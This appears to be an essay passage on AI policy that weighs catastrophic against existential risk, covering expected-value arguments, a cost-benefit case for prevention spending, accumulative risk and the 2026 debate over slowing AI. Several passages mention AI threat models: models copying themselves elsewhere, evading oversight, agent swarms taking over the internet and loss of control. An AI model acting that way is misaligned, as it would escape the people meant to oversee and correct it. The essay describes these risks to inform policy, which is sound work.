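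Many people reject the idea that never being born is a loss to anyone. They can still regard extinction as the worst of all disasters because it would kill eight billion people, but they won't accept that the absence of future generations makes it a million times worse than those deaths alone.

Others object that large enough stakes can outweigh any probability, however small. Suppose a government could either save 9,000 people for certain or pay for research that lowers existential risk by one in a trillion (10^-12). With 10^16 future lives at stake, the research saves 10,000 in expectation, so a strict calculation lets the 9,000 die. Philosophers call a theory that always accepts such trades fanatical. Such a theory is troubling partly because nobody can measure an effect of one in a trillion, so the decision would depend on small errors in a guess. If the true effect were a hundred times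 smaller, the research would save only 100 lives in expectation, and if the research slightly raised the risk, it would do more harm than good.

This objection is weaker against estimates like Ord's or Coxon's, because one in ten is not a tiny probability. It applies better to the claim that a particular grant or law would reduce the risk by a tiny amount. Nor does the fact that the estimates are very uncertain by itself justify treating them as zero. Someone who is 90 percent sure that AI can't cause extinction, and gives it a 1 percent chance if it can, should put the risk at 0.1 percent, which is 80 times the probability at which extinction matched the catastrophe.

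In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad identifies a different problem. High existential risk shortens the future humanity can expect, which reduces the value of protecting it. If the chance of extinction is one in six in every century, humanity can expect to survive five more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from the present century raises that only to six, because the risk returns in the next one. Anything like Bostrom's figure requires the risk to be high now and then fall to almost nothing for a very long time. Ord thinks this could happen if humanity gets through the present period and becomes wiser, but that is a further assumption and hard to test.

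### A case that counts only people alive today

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid most of this dispute in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't count at all. They rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than CNAS's. Using Ord's estimates for AI (10 percent), engineered pandemics (3 percent) and full-scale nuclear war (5 percent), they calculate at least a 17 percent chance of such an event within a century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade would then be about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

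Next they consider a ten-year program of vaccine research, better detection of new diseases, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the program would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies put a price on saving a life by studying how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost, and about $510 billion of that $646 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

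The weakest number in the calculation is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low estimate but don't derive from data. If their other assumptions hold, the program would fail the test if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. Their estimate is also conservative in leaving out foreign lives and smaller catastrophes.

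Their argument both supports and complicates CNAS's position. It justifies work on biological attacks and nuclear war without appealing to the distant future, but it also justifies research on keeping control of AI on the same grounds. Shulman and Thornley also think this program would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy devoted to future generations, because the most effective measures already pass the cost-benefit test.

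### If there is little time between the two

Postponing work on existential risk made more sense when the risk seemed distant. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms. It accepted that they would eventually have to deal with existential risk, but found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician, and so concluded that there was "still plenty of time".

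Thirteen months later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of its research work. The gap between the two kinds of capability is now probably a few years, and some researchers think the danger is closer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". According to Veiga, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Such a takeover would be a catastrophe, though people might recover from it.

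Governments often need several years to act. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. If officials spent that long on catastrophic risks before turning to existential ones, they could use up all the time between the arrival of the two.

### How a catastrophe could become existential

A catastrophe might also lead to something worse. An engineered pandemic could set off a war, or a nuclear exchange could destroy harvests and governments far from the fighting. Even a small chance of extinction can greatly raise the expected death toll. If a catastrophe that killed a million people had a 1 in 8,000 chance of leading to extinction, that chance would add as many expected deaths as the catastrophe itself. A 1 in 1,000 chance would add eight times as many.

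Nobody knows the real figure. Dozens of wars, famines and epidemics have each killed more than a million people without ending civilization, which is good evidence that collapse is uncommon. But a few dozen cases are too few to distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 8,000, and none of them involved an attacker or an AI system that might take advantage of the disorder.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, thinks existential risk could also build up without any single great disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes a "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from an "accumulative" one. In the second, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of rights reinforce each other for years. They weaken a society's institutions until a shock that the society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

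If she is right, the line between catastrophic and existential risk is less clear than Drexel and Withers suggest. Like her, they worry that AI will degrade the information people need in a crisis. Her account strengthens their case for acting on nearer harms but weakens their reason for treating existential risk as a separate, later problem. It also supports people who would rather work on surveillance or job losses than on weapons.

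The main doubt is whether these harms accumulate, since societies repair damage and often pass better laws after a scandal or a crash. Kasirzadeh's account also gives no measurable point at which accumulated harms become an existential threat, so it would be hard to tell a dangerous decline from a temporary one.

### Where the priorities compete

Many measures reduce both kinds of risk. Protecting a model from theft keeps it away from terrorists and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. CNAS recommends better testing of general-purpose models, which could reveal an ability to plan an attack or to evade oversight. Amodei made a similar connection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), writing that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and testing, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well people can see what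 it is doing, and whether anyone will hold it back.

Amodei also proposed five principles for AI legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees) would help against a bioweapon plot as much as against a disobedient AI. The other two are a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace of progress at the leading companies.

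The priorities conflict most over speed. A slowdown gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI, and it may also reduce catastrophic risk by giving biologists and software companies more time to prepare. But it delays medical advances and better defensive tools, and if only the leading companies slow down, open-weight models without safeguards will catch up with them. Someone worried mainly about hacking might want defenders to get the best possible model quickly, while someone worried mainly about extinction might prefer that nobody build it yet. CNAS wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, which is hard to combine with a long pause.

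Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5 percent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 percent, because he expects humanity would probably recover. A government that ranked dangers by existential risk alone would treat AI as 100 times more important than nuclear war, while one that wanted to save people now living would put the two much closer together. Conversely, refuges where a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilization might reduce existential risk, but they would save almost nobody in a catastrophe.

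People and money don't always move easily between work on nearer risks and work on more distant ones. A virologist who screens DNA orders could not simply switch to studying how AI systems reason, so paying for one doesn't necessarily take staff from the other. Senior officials' attention, AI engineers' time and expensive chips are easier to redirect, so using them for one kind of work leaves less for the other.

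### The dispute of September 2026

This argument became very public after the resignation of Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He listed loss of control alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and proposed a slowdown as an answer to all of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

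Others opposed slowing down or thought the warnings were exaggerated. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, though he accepted a need for some regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use, told a conference audience to "run as fast as you can" (the Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

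The Pentagon's reaction points to a practical advantage of the CNAS approach. Officials who dismiss talk of extinction may still act to prevent a biological attack or an accident in a command system, because protecting the country from those is already their job. Some of what they do would probably also reduce existential risk.

Critics on the left distrusted the companies' motives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called existential risk a "highly convenient" subject for executives as public opposition grew to data centers and to AI in classrooms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that the claims were overblown and that companies were really engaged in regulatory capture, or gaining control of the rules meant to restrain them. In opposing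 essays on the news site Zeteo, Nate Soares argued that the threat to humanity is real, while Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that such predictions impress investors and that the companies' environmental damage is the greater danger.

The companies have an interest in how people see their products, but we can't tell from that whether the danger is real. The commercial motive is also less simple than Marx suggests. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during that week's warnings, and Coxon was leaving the industry when he gave his warning. Gebru's charge is easier to check because it concerns what companies ask for. A company that wanted only to regulate itself would have little reason to propose outside evaluators, though it could still try to influence who they are and what they may publish.

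Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not it could cause extinction, and that private companies shouldn't have so much power over it. Its view of the risks is fairly close to CNAS's, but the policy it favors is much less friendly to the industry.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

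Part of Lennard's complaint is that talk of extinction draws concern away from nearer harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different news headlines about AI. Some warned of a threat to humanity, others described present harms such as bias, and others described benefits. The participants then said how worried they were about various risks.

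Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about a threat to humanity made people more worried about that threat, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, and their samples were large enough that a big drop in concern about present harms would probably have shown up.

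The experiments address only part of the complaint. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can debate two bills in the same week. The experiments also measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, so they can't show how years of such warnings affect budgets, news coverage or young researchers' careers. And because they compared extinction with harms like bias, they don't show whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from the dangers in between, which CNAS feared people would overlook.

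Veiga's September article on the extinction warnings also covered AI-assisted cyberattacks and research that could have led to biological weapons. In that case, the larger fear brought some attention to these nearer dangers, but one article isn't enough to tell how often this happens or whether the attention lasts long enough to change a policy.
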